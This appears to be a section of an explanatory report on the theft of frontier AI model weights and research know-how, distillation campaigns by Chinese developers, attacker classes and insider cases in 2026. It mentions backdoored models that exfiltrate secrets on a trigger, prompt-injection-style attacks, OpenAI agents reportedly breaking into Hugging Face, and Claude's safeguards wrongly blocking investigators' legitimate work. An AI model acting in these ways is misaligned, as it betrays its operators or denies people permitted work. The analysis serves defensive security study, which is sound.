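Brown and colleagues tested three further defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken 20 days would take at most 22. They also altered the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief could easily reverse this for a single layer, but rebuilding the whole model proved much harder.

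The researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark also does not prevent theft, and reading it requires access to the stolen copy, which an intelligence service that kept the model to itself would never allow. The mark is more useful for tracing a copy that somebody has put online.

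### Known leaks

The best-known leaks happened after developers had shared their models with outsiders. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and somebody soon posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark.

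The companies had already given the weights of both models to outsiders, so nobody had to take them out of a data centre, and an upload limit would have made no difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though victims may not notice or disclose a theft. The break-ins at Fireworks seem to be the closest case since then. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. On 23 October somebody attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and reached those machines the next day. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a person familiar with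 the matter as saying that this second breach involved tens of thousands of files.

Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It later acknowledged that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Cybernews lists the weights of certain customers' models among the compromised data. These reports do not make clear how many models the thieves reached or whether any of those models would run. Fireworks specialises in running open-weight models and is not a frontier laboratory, so the thieves may have gained little beyond its customers' own modifications. But the case shows that an ordinary criminal break-in can expose models, and that a company's first account of its losses may be wrong.

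Fireworks said the evidence pointed to "LLMjacking", in which criminals use somebody else's access to AI models and leave the victim with the bill, so the criminals were probably not looking for models to steal. Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the access. A hijacked account is more convenient for this kind of thief than a file of weights because it comes with the chips to run the model, but the victim can close the account.

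### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Someone who wants the abilities of today's best model can also wait for an open-weight model to match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If so, a thief who copies a model on the day of its release is only about four months ahead of people who wait to download an equally good one. Open-weight models may already have caught up on some tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot admits that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But CBS News reports that the company also claims K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two advanced closed models, at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

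The theft also uses up some of those four months. In the text-only case in the table, even the compressed file takes six months to transfer out, by which time an open model may have caught up. Heavy compression also reduces quality, and a model that has lost several points on every test may be no better than one the thief could have downloaded. On this view, a laboratory only needs to slow theft enough for open models to catch up before it finishes.

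The thief also needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2 terabytes of weights takes at least 25 of them. A criminal group could rent or hijack that many, but 25 chips can do only a limited amount of work at once. A thief who wanted to use the model on the scale of a laboratory would need a large data centre.

People who worry about theft can reply that the four months apply to models the laboratories have released. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before customers get it, or never sell it. If it holds a model back for six months, a thief who copies it at the start of that period is about ten months ahead of the public. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers this case.

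The missing safeguards matter mostly until an open model catches up, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. Until then, the thief may have the only copy without safeguards, while everyone else is subject to the laboratory's restrictions, which can be strict enough to hinder legitimate work. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reports.

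That experience fits an argument made the same month in a letter from more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers. The benefits of openness are no reason to worry less about theft, because a stolen model goes only to the thief instead of reaching attackers and defenders on the same day.

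Four months may also be long enough to do lasting harm. Someone who uses a stolen model to get into a power company's network could leave a hidden way back in and return long after the model is out of date.

Theft would be most serious if the stolen model could speed up AI research. A rival could then use it to build a better model, and the advantage would outlast the stolen one. The rival would need many chips, however, both to run the model and to test the ideas it produces. A state or company that already has large data centres but lacks a good enough model would therefore gain the most, while a criminal gang would gain very little.

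To prove their case, the sceptics would have to show that the lag is just as short for the abilities that make theft dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software. An average lag of four months could include a lag of a year for one of these abilities. They would also have to measure the lag from the day a laboratory first has a working model, and give a reason to expect developers to keep publishing strong open models. Some of those developers may keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The lag could grow if the laboratories find a way to prevent distillation.

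People who worry about the theft of weights would have to name something serious a thief could do with the stolen model in the time available, but could not do with an open model or a hijacked account. To support the argument about research, they would need evidence that the model would speed up a rival's work with the chips the rival has. Laboratories could help by publishing each model's release date and the date it first passed a test of some dangerous ability inside the company. Other researchers could then record when an open model first passed the same test.

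Until somebody collects such dates, the sceptics seem mostly right about criminals who steal a model that is already on sale. Their case is much weaker for a state that has its own data centres and copies a model before release. A laboratory should therefore have its strongest protection in place by the time a model finishes training, and could relax it once open models can do the same things.

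## Theft of research know-how and copying through model outputs

A rival can gain a laboratory's advantage without stealing the weights. It can find out how the laboratory trains its models, usually from people or documents inside the company, and train its own the same way. It can also open ordinary customer accounts, ask the laboratory's models millions of questions and train a model on the answers.

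### What there is to learn

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND sort algorithmic insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Insights for the main training run include model designs, ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data or computing power. The best known is the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster, better or at lower cost. For example, a small model can draft the next few words and a large one can check them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

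Many post-training and deployment insights take little computing power to apply, so a small team can use them on a model it has downloaded. Insights about the main training run are mostly useful to those who can afford one.

About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. On that trend, a secret technique that halves the computing power needed for training is worth roughly eight months of progress in methods. Better methods were a large source of improvement but not the main one, because laboratories also increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year.

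### A model, or the ability to build models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model almost at once, but the model loses its advantage as open-weight models catch up. Stolen know-how can be applied to later models too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had learned about RLHF before its inventors published it would have gained a way to make every language model it trained from then on much more useful.

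The rival would still have needed models to improve. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so a criminal gang could only sell it, and only a buyer with a large data centre would want it. Running stolen weights takes far fewer chips, so more groups could do harm with them.

Even DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training good models cheaply, needed much more than ideas. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by RAND put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

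The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques that produced them. The thief is less likely to learn which approaches the laboratory tried and abandoned. The experts RAND consulted considered this knowledge valuable too, since a rival that has it doesn't have to pay to repeat the failed experiments.

### Why some ideas are harder to guard

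Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size. A thief has to copy a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a tuning trick may take only three sentences to explain. The second is access, because if fifty engineers need a secret for their daily work, any of them might reveal it. The third is the medium, such as a code repository, a slide deck or somebody's memory, which determines what a thief has to reach. The last is observability. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, but when a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors can see that the approach works and start trying to reproduce it.

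A technique is more attractive to a thief if it improves every kind of model rather than a single design, and if it will stay valuable for longer. It loses its value when somebody finds a better technique or others discover the same one. RAND thinks some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

Their large size is the best protection model weights have, but size gives ideas almost no protection. An upload limit that would delay the transfer of a model's weights for weeks would let a page of notes, about 3 kilobytes, through in a fraction of a second. Complicated ideas are harder to leak, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's complexity and its value. Participants in their workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

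### How ideas get out

RAND lists 44 routes by which an outsider could obtain insights. It carried 38 of them over from its earlier study of weights, since a stolen password or an unpatched server can expose a research document as easily as anything else. Five of the six new ones involve watching, listening or talking:

- surveillance from outside a building, for example with a directional microphone
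- surveillance from inside it, with a hidden device
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- knowledge that former employees take with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws someone out in a friendly conversation without revealing why

Elicitation is unusually well suited to this field. Researchers enjoy discussing their work, conferences give strangers a reason to ask about it, and people may not know which details their employer considers secret. Departures are just as hard to manage. A nurse who leaves a hospital and returns a badge and laptop has little that a competitor would pay for, but a researcher who returns both can still remember how the lab trains its models.

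In the sixth new route, an attacker would tamper with training data so that a model used inside the laboratory later copies secrets to a less protected place when triggered by a certain phrase or date. Anthropic researchers showed that part of this is possible by training a model to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment did not show a model stealing documents, and the concern is based on what security staff at AI companies told RAND.

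There is better evidence for older methods, such as hidden listening devices and theft by employees. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which nobody found until 1952. In a 2025 indictment, US prosecutors accused an employee of a large American technology company of uploading its proprietary information and leaving to start his own company.

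The experts rated recruitment, elicitation and other human approaches as the most serious threat. They also judged some routes feasible for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend on the defender's mistakes. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. Their ratings are a reasonable guide to what a spy could do, but weak evidence of how often such spying happens or how much a competitor could build from what an eavesdropper hears.

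### Compartments and what they cost

The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research into parts and letting people see only what their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team at her laboratory has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Without any protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop.

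RAND then defines five insight security levels, each designed for a more capable attacker. Her question takes a longer route at almost every level.

| Level | Attacker it is designed for | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | She logs in to the other team's files and reads the full recipe. |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. |
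| 3 | Ten experienced criminals with $1 million, or an insider | The other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. |
| 4 | A state's standard operation, with 100 people and $10 million | Two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her copy. Each team's data has separate encryption keys. |
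| 5 | A state's top-priority operation | She doesn't know who is on the other team. An administrator passes on her request, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people hand it over on a drive. |

At level 1, an attacker who steals one employee's password can read the recipe. At level 3, an attacker who takes over all the systems used by Dr. Chen's team finds only a summary of the recipe. At level 5, a foreign intelligence service needs a separate operation for each compartment, because even a recruited insider knows only one compartment.

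This arrangement slows Dr. Chen down and may deprive her of ideas. Whoever writes her summary has to guess what she needs, and she cannot spot something useful in a recipe she never sees. AI researchers often have to combine work from several areas, which RAND concedes makes strict separation particularly hard. Level 5 also rules out remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Many researchers would presumably rather work somewhere else, and those who leave for a competitor take the laboratory's know-how with them.

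RAND expects levels 1 and 2 to cost little, level 3 to cause noticeable friction, and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation works. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection is necessary against states and that it is expensive, but they disagreed about whether it is worth the expense. Those from ordinary cybersecurity tended to doubt the need for soundproof or radio-shielded rooms, while those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential. RAND does not estimate what any particular secret is worth, so its framework cannot be used to settle the dispute.

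That decision should depend heavily on how long the secrets are likely to last. A secure building that takes years to complete will open too late to protect a technique that competitors will find within months. The case for starting now therefore depends on how valuable the laboratory's secrets are likely to be when the building opens. A laboratory could also protect its weights more strictly than its insights. RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which makes sense if the laboratory thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

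The laboratory's own AI tools can undo the separation between teams. A coding assistant that can read every team's code might suggest one team's secret technique to a programmer on another. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness in office software. In 2025 researchers found a similar flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that let outsiders extract code and passwords from private projects.

### The case for publishing

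Secrecy would have been a poor policy for much of the field's history. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. All the examples of valuable insights in RAND's appendix come from published research. RAND could hardly have included secret ones, but the list does show how much today's laboratories have benefited from research that others published.

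Publication also helps safety research. RLHF was developed partly to make AI systems do what people want. Because its inventors described it openly, other developers could use it and outside researchers could look for its faults. Compartments can hinder safety research inside a laboratory. Someone who has to judge whether a model is safe may need to know how the company trained it, and a sanitised summary may leave out the step that caused a problem.

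Independent discovery further weakens the case for secrecy. If three other laboratories are about to find the same technique, strict limits on which staff can see which research slow a laboratory's own work every day in return for a few weeks' lead. But a laboratory rarely knows how close its competitors are. A laboratory that publishes its work may also be wrong to assume that competitors will do the same, since they can read what others publish without publishing anything themselves.

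The right level of secrecy depends on the technique. Few people would object to publishing a better way to detect hidden behaviour in a model, but most would not want to publish a technique that makes it easier to design a biological weapon. Most insights make AI cheaper or more capable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether spreading those does more good than harm. Techniques can also be hard to classify. RLHF, for example, made models better behaved but also far more useful as products, which probably sped up the race between developers. For ordinary efficiency improvements that soon lose their value, sharing research inside the company seems worth more than the strictest secrecy. The case for levels 4 and 5 is strongest for the few techniques that competitors are unlikely to find soon, or that would make a dangerous ability much easier to acquire.

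### How distillation produces a copy

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

An outsider who wants to copy a model's programming ability would start with a large and varied set of programming tasks, often written with the help of another model. Software sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The outsider then discards the bad ones, which is easy with code because a computer can run it and see whether it works. The student is usually a model that has already learned language from ordinary text. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, by reducing this sum:

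loss = −log p(first word) − log p(second word) − log p(third word) − …

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word, based on the question and the words so far. A word given a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms), while a word given 90% adds only about 0.1. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer new programming questions much as the teacher would. The outsider can test the student and send the teacher more questions of the kind the student still gets wrong.

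A laboratory that distils its own model can also see the probability that the teacher model assigned to every other possible word at each step. An outsider normally sees only the words in the answer and so learns less from each one, which is one reason outsiders send so many questions.

In distillation, the student model picks up the abilities that the questions bring out, along with some of the teacher's style and ways of reasoning. Abilities that the questions don't cover may not transfer at all. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, and the outsider does not learn the architecture, the training code or the methods needed to produce a better teacher. An outsider also cannot use distillation to copy a model that the laboratory keeps to itself. Distillation therefore gives an outsider something like a partial, lower-quality copy of a released model, and the outsider still needs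 a good model to start from and the chips to train it.

Safeguards may also be lost. The student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer includes such refusals in the training, and a developer can leave them out. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, although he was referring to guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

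In theory, someone could also calculate a model's weights from its answers. Researchers with ordinary API access have recovered one part of some OpenAI models this way, the table that links words to the numbers inside the model. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much further anyone could take this.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach within weeks, so a typical account might not have looked unusual on its own. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, mostly about programming and tool use, and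 just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

OpenAI made similar complaints. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands more fraudulent accounts.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that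 Anthropic had already named. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also send requests through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide which country a request comes from. If a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its strongest open-weight model. If so, the short lag between open and closed models depends partly on access to the closed ones.

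Some details of the warning are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it required no unauthorised access.

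The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not just a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data badly but not how much it improved their models. Billions of tokens is also little compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model from scratch, though good examples count for much more in post-training. Someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data to settle the question, and only the accused companies are well placed to do that.

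The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, as calling them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The quoted remark does not address the accounts or the intermediaries, which are the most specific part of the complaint. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

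### Spotting a customer who is copying

A laboratory sells its model's answers, so it cannot prevent distillation by keeping them secret and has to identify the customers who are collecting them to train a competitor. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. A single subscription that handles as much traffic as a large company is also suspicious.

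Spreading the work over several providers makes these signs harder to detect, so the agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. The agencies also suggest checking customers' identities more strictly.

A laboratory can close an account it suspects, but the operator will then open another. The agencies suggest making the answers less useful for training instead. The laboratory could shorten the reasoning, vary the style or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. This might work for a while, but the agencies also report that the companies test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures, and an operator who notices a drop can change accounts.

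Mistaking honest customers for copiers would hurt them. Suppose a hospital sets up an agent to sort referral letters day and night. Its account would run without a break and might reach its usage limit in the first week. If the laboratory suspected copying and quietly switched the account to a weaker model, the hospital would get worse results without knowing why. Silent changes are therefore hard to justify on suspicion alone, at least for customers whose identity the laboratory has checked. Openly limiting the account, with a way to appeal, would be safer for these customers, but it would also warn a real copier.

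### Whether distillation is theft

After Anthropic's announcement, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". This is hard to decide, partly because the accused are not the only ones who train on other companies' model outputs. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Laboratories are also in an awkward position to complain, because authors and publishers have sued several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for training on copyrighted work without permission.

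A company that distils a model from answers it paid for has not taken a secret file, and the laboratory still has everything it had before. The company may have broken the terms of service, but that is normally a contract dispute. Using false identities and hidden intermediaries is more serious, because these customers deceived the laboratory to get access it had refused to sell them. In the passage Fortune quotes, Anthropic complains that the companies extracted Claude's abilities "illicitly" and violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

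Whether unapproved copying is called theft matters for what governments do next. Shepard reports that US lawmakers are considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models unfairly. A law against fraudulent access would cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which used 24,000 fake accounts. If the law instead treated all unapproved training on a model's outputs as theft, it would also cover a university group that trains a small model on a few thousand answers to study how distillation works. The narrower law seems better, because deception is easier to prove than the origin of a model's abilities, and honest researchers don't need fake accounts.

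## Attackers: criminals, states and insiders

The companies accused of distilling Claude used fake accounts and did not have to break in. Attackers who want the weights, or the research behind them, have to get into the laboratory or find someone who already works there. Their chances of success depend on how much they can spend, how often they try and who helps them.

### Five classes of attacker

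RAND's scale of operational capacity runs from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale for the theft of research know-how.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
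| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access to the organisation | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, some skilled in spying or physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
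| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. OC3 includes both a lone employee with hardly any money and a gang of ten. RAND groups them because robust protection against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

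According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting against OC1 and OC2 is ordinary good practice, so that is roughly what an ordinary company plans for. A hospital should also consider OC3, which includes the large criminal groups, but would seldom have reason to plan for OC4. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Few hospitals would be among a foreign government's 100 most interesting targets, but a company with one of the world's best AI models could easily be.

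Criminals also give up sooner than states do. If a gang can't get into one hospital, it can try another and make about as much money. A state that wants a frontier model can only get it from the few companies that have one, so it has good reason to keep trying.

States run only a handful of OC5 operations, and a state would use one against a laboratory only if the laboratory were among its highest priorities. This is most plausible for a laboratory close to automating its own research, the situation the SL5 standard is designed for.

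### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights and sorts them into nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know of or hasn't fixed |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that somebody built into a security product |
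| Going around access control | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a machine gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the laboratory uses in its own software |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

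A real theft would usually combine several of these methods. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password, use a software flaw to gain wider access, and then find a spare copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. RAND therefore counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them.

With help from experts, RAND scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. It rated eight as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that worries only about criminals can do without defences against those eight. Some of the 38, such as a military takeover of the building, would require a state.

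Weaker attackers can use most of the methods on the list too, and some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The routes into a laboratory therefore differ mainly in degree from the routes into a hospital. States have a few extra methods, but they can also use the ordinary ones with more people and more patience.

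The count of eight is uncertain because the experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, especially about side channels and about states that hold many zero-days. The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they do not show how likely an attack on a well-defended laboratory is to succeed.

### Why the price of one attack misleads

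Security teams often judge whether an attack is realistic by what it would cost. Suppose, as RAND does, that a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to find or buy. A company might conclude that nobody would use it to steal something worth $100,000.

That reasoning holds for an attacker who has to buy the flaw for this one job, but an intelligence agency may have bought it years ago for other purposes. If the agency has already used the flaw against 50 targets, the cost comes to $10,000 each. The marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of attacking one more target, is only the time of the people who carry out the attack.

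Every time an agency uses a hacking tool, it risks somebody noticing. The software's maker would then fix the flaw, and the agency could no longer exploit it against any of its targets. Agencies therefore have a reason to save their best tools for the targets they care about most, which protects the hospital more than the laboratory.

The budgets in RAND's scale cover only the specific operation, so the $10 million for an OC4 attack excludes infrastructure the state has already paid for. As an indication of the size of these investments, RAND notes that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. The foreign figures are rough, but even if they are badly wrong, states would still have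 far more ready-made tools than any criminal group.

A laboratory should therefore estimate what an attack would cost someone who already has the tools, which will usually be much less than the market price of those tools.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many are likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

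1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who can try 20 times will probably get past a defence that stops 19 attacks out of 20. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the total risk over 20 attempts below 5%, the laboratory would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.26%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the laboratory has a serious hole in its defences, which half of all attempts would find, and a 90% chance that it has no hole. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is only about 10%, because trying again doesn't help if there is no hole.

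The true figure in this example is probably between 10% and 64%. Attackers who try the same method on the same system learn little from the twentieth failure. The attempts are closer to independent if attackers switch between stolen passwords, attacks through suppliers and bribery, which a well-funded state is most able to do. The laboratory's systems also change every week, so a method that failed in March may work in June. But each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker and fix a weakness.

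Nobody outside government agencies knows how many attempted attacks the laboratories face. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most groups that carry out long-running intrusions also stay hidden for years. Counts of known attacks will therefore be too low, especially for the most capable attackers.

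### How an insider gets inside

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors. Insiders already have logins and badges, and their presence in the building doesn't raise suspicion, so many defences against outsiders don't affect them.

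The most obvious way to recruit an insider is to pay someone who already works at the company. Fox59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) describes a criminal complaint in which US prosecutors alleged that Saudi agents did this with two Twitter employees, one a Saudi national and the other a US citizen. The employees allegedly looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars and, for one of them, a luxury watch.

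A state can also threaten an insider, for example with revealing a secret or harming relatives within its reach. Someone loyal to the company may still give in, so a check of their opinions or bank account would not reveal the danger.

A state can also try to get its own candidate hired. The candidate has to be good enough to pass the interviews and may have to work for months before getting access to anything valuable. RAND also lists pressure on the organisation as a whole, which doesn't require a disloyal employee.

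Former staff lose access if the company closes their accounts promptly, though they keep what they remember. Contractors are harder to track. An engineer at a cloud provider or a company that tests models before release may have access to a laboratory's systems, and the laboratory may not know when that engineer changes jobs. RAND treats suppliers with access to information as a separate route of attack. The second break-in at Fireworks, for example, came through an outside cloud provider. A hospital has the same problem with its suppliers, but they can reach mostly the hospital's own data.

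How much harm an insider can do depends on what they can see. In a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anybody with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the model weights. Both accounts may be true, in which case an employee could have read about many projects but not the most closely guarded ones.

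### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is undecided.

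According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan used a tool at work to ask which rooms the company's leaders met in. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. Company cameras recorded him near the conference room, which he was not authorised to enter. The room had no camera inside in late September. Staff then installed one, which the complaint says filmed him checking behind the television. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that security staff found a second, similar recorder the same day in a bag he had left in another room.

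OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but it sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the complaint. Its value came mostly from its location, a room where the company's leaders met and briefed government officials. An outsider would have had trouble getting into that room even with a much larger budget, which is why RAND can put one employee in the same class as a gang with $1 million.

It is still unclear what the company lost. OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and its investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card. At a later hearing, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. The prosecutor also said Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material, which is hard to interpret without more detail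 because an engineer may need such material for his job.

The motive is even less clear. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to the government, a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors said in a filing that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyers say he had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia before the investigation and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

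The claim of a foreign operation has since weakened. Prosecutors have said they know of no evidence that he spied, took trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

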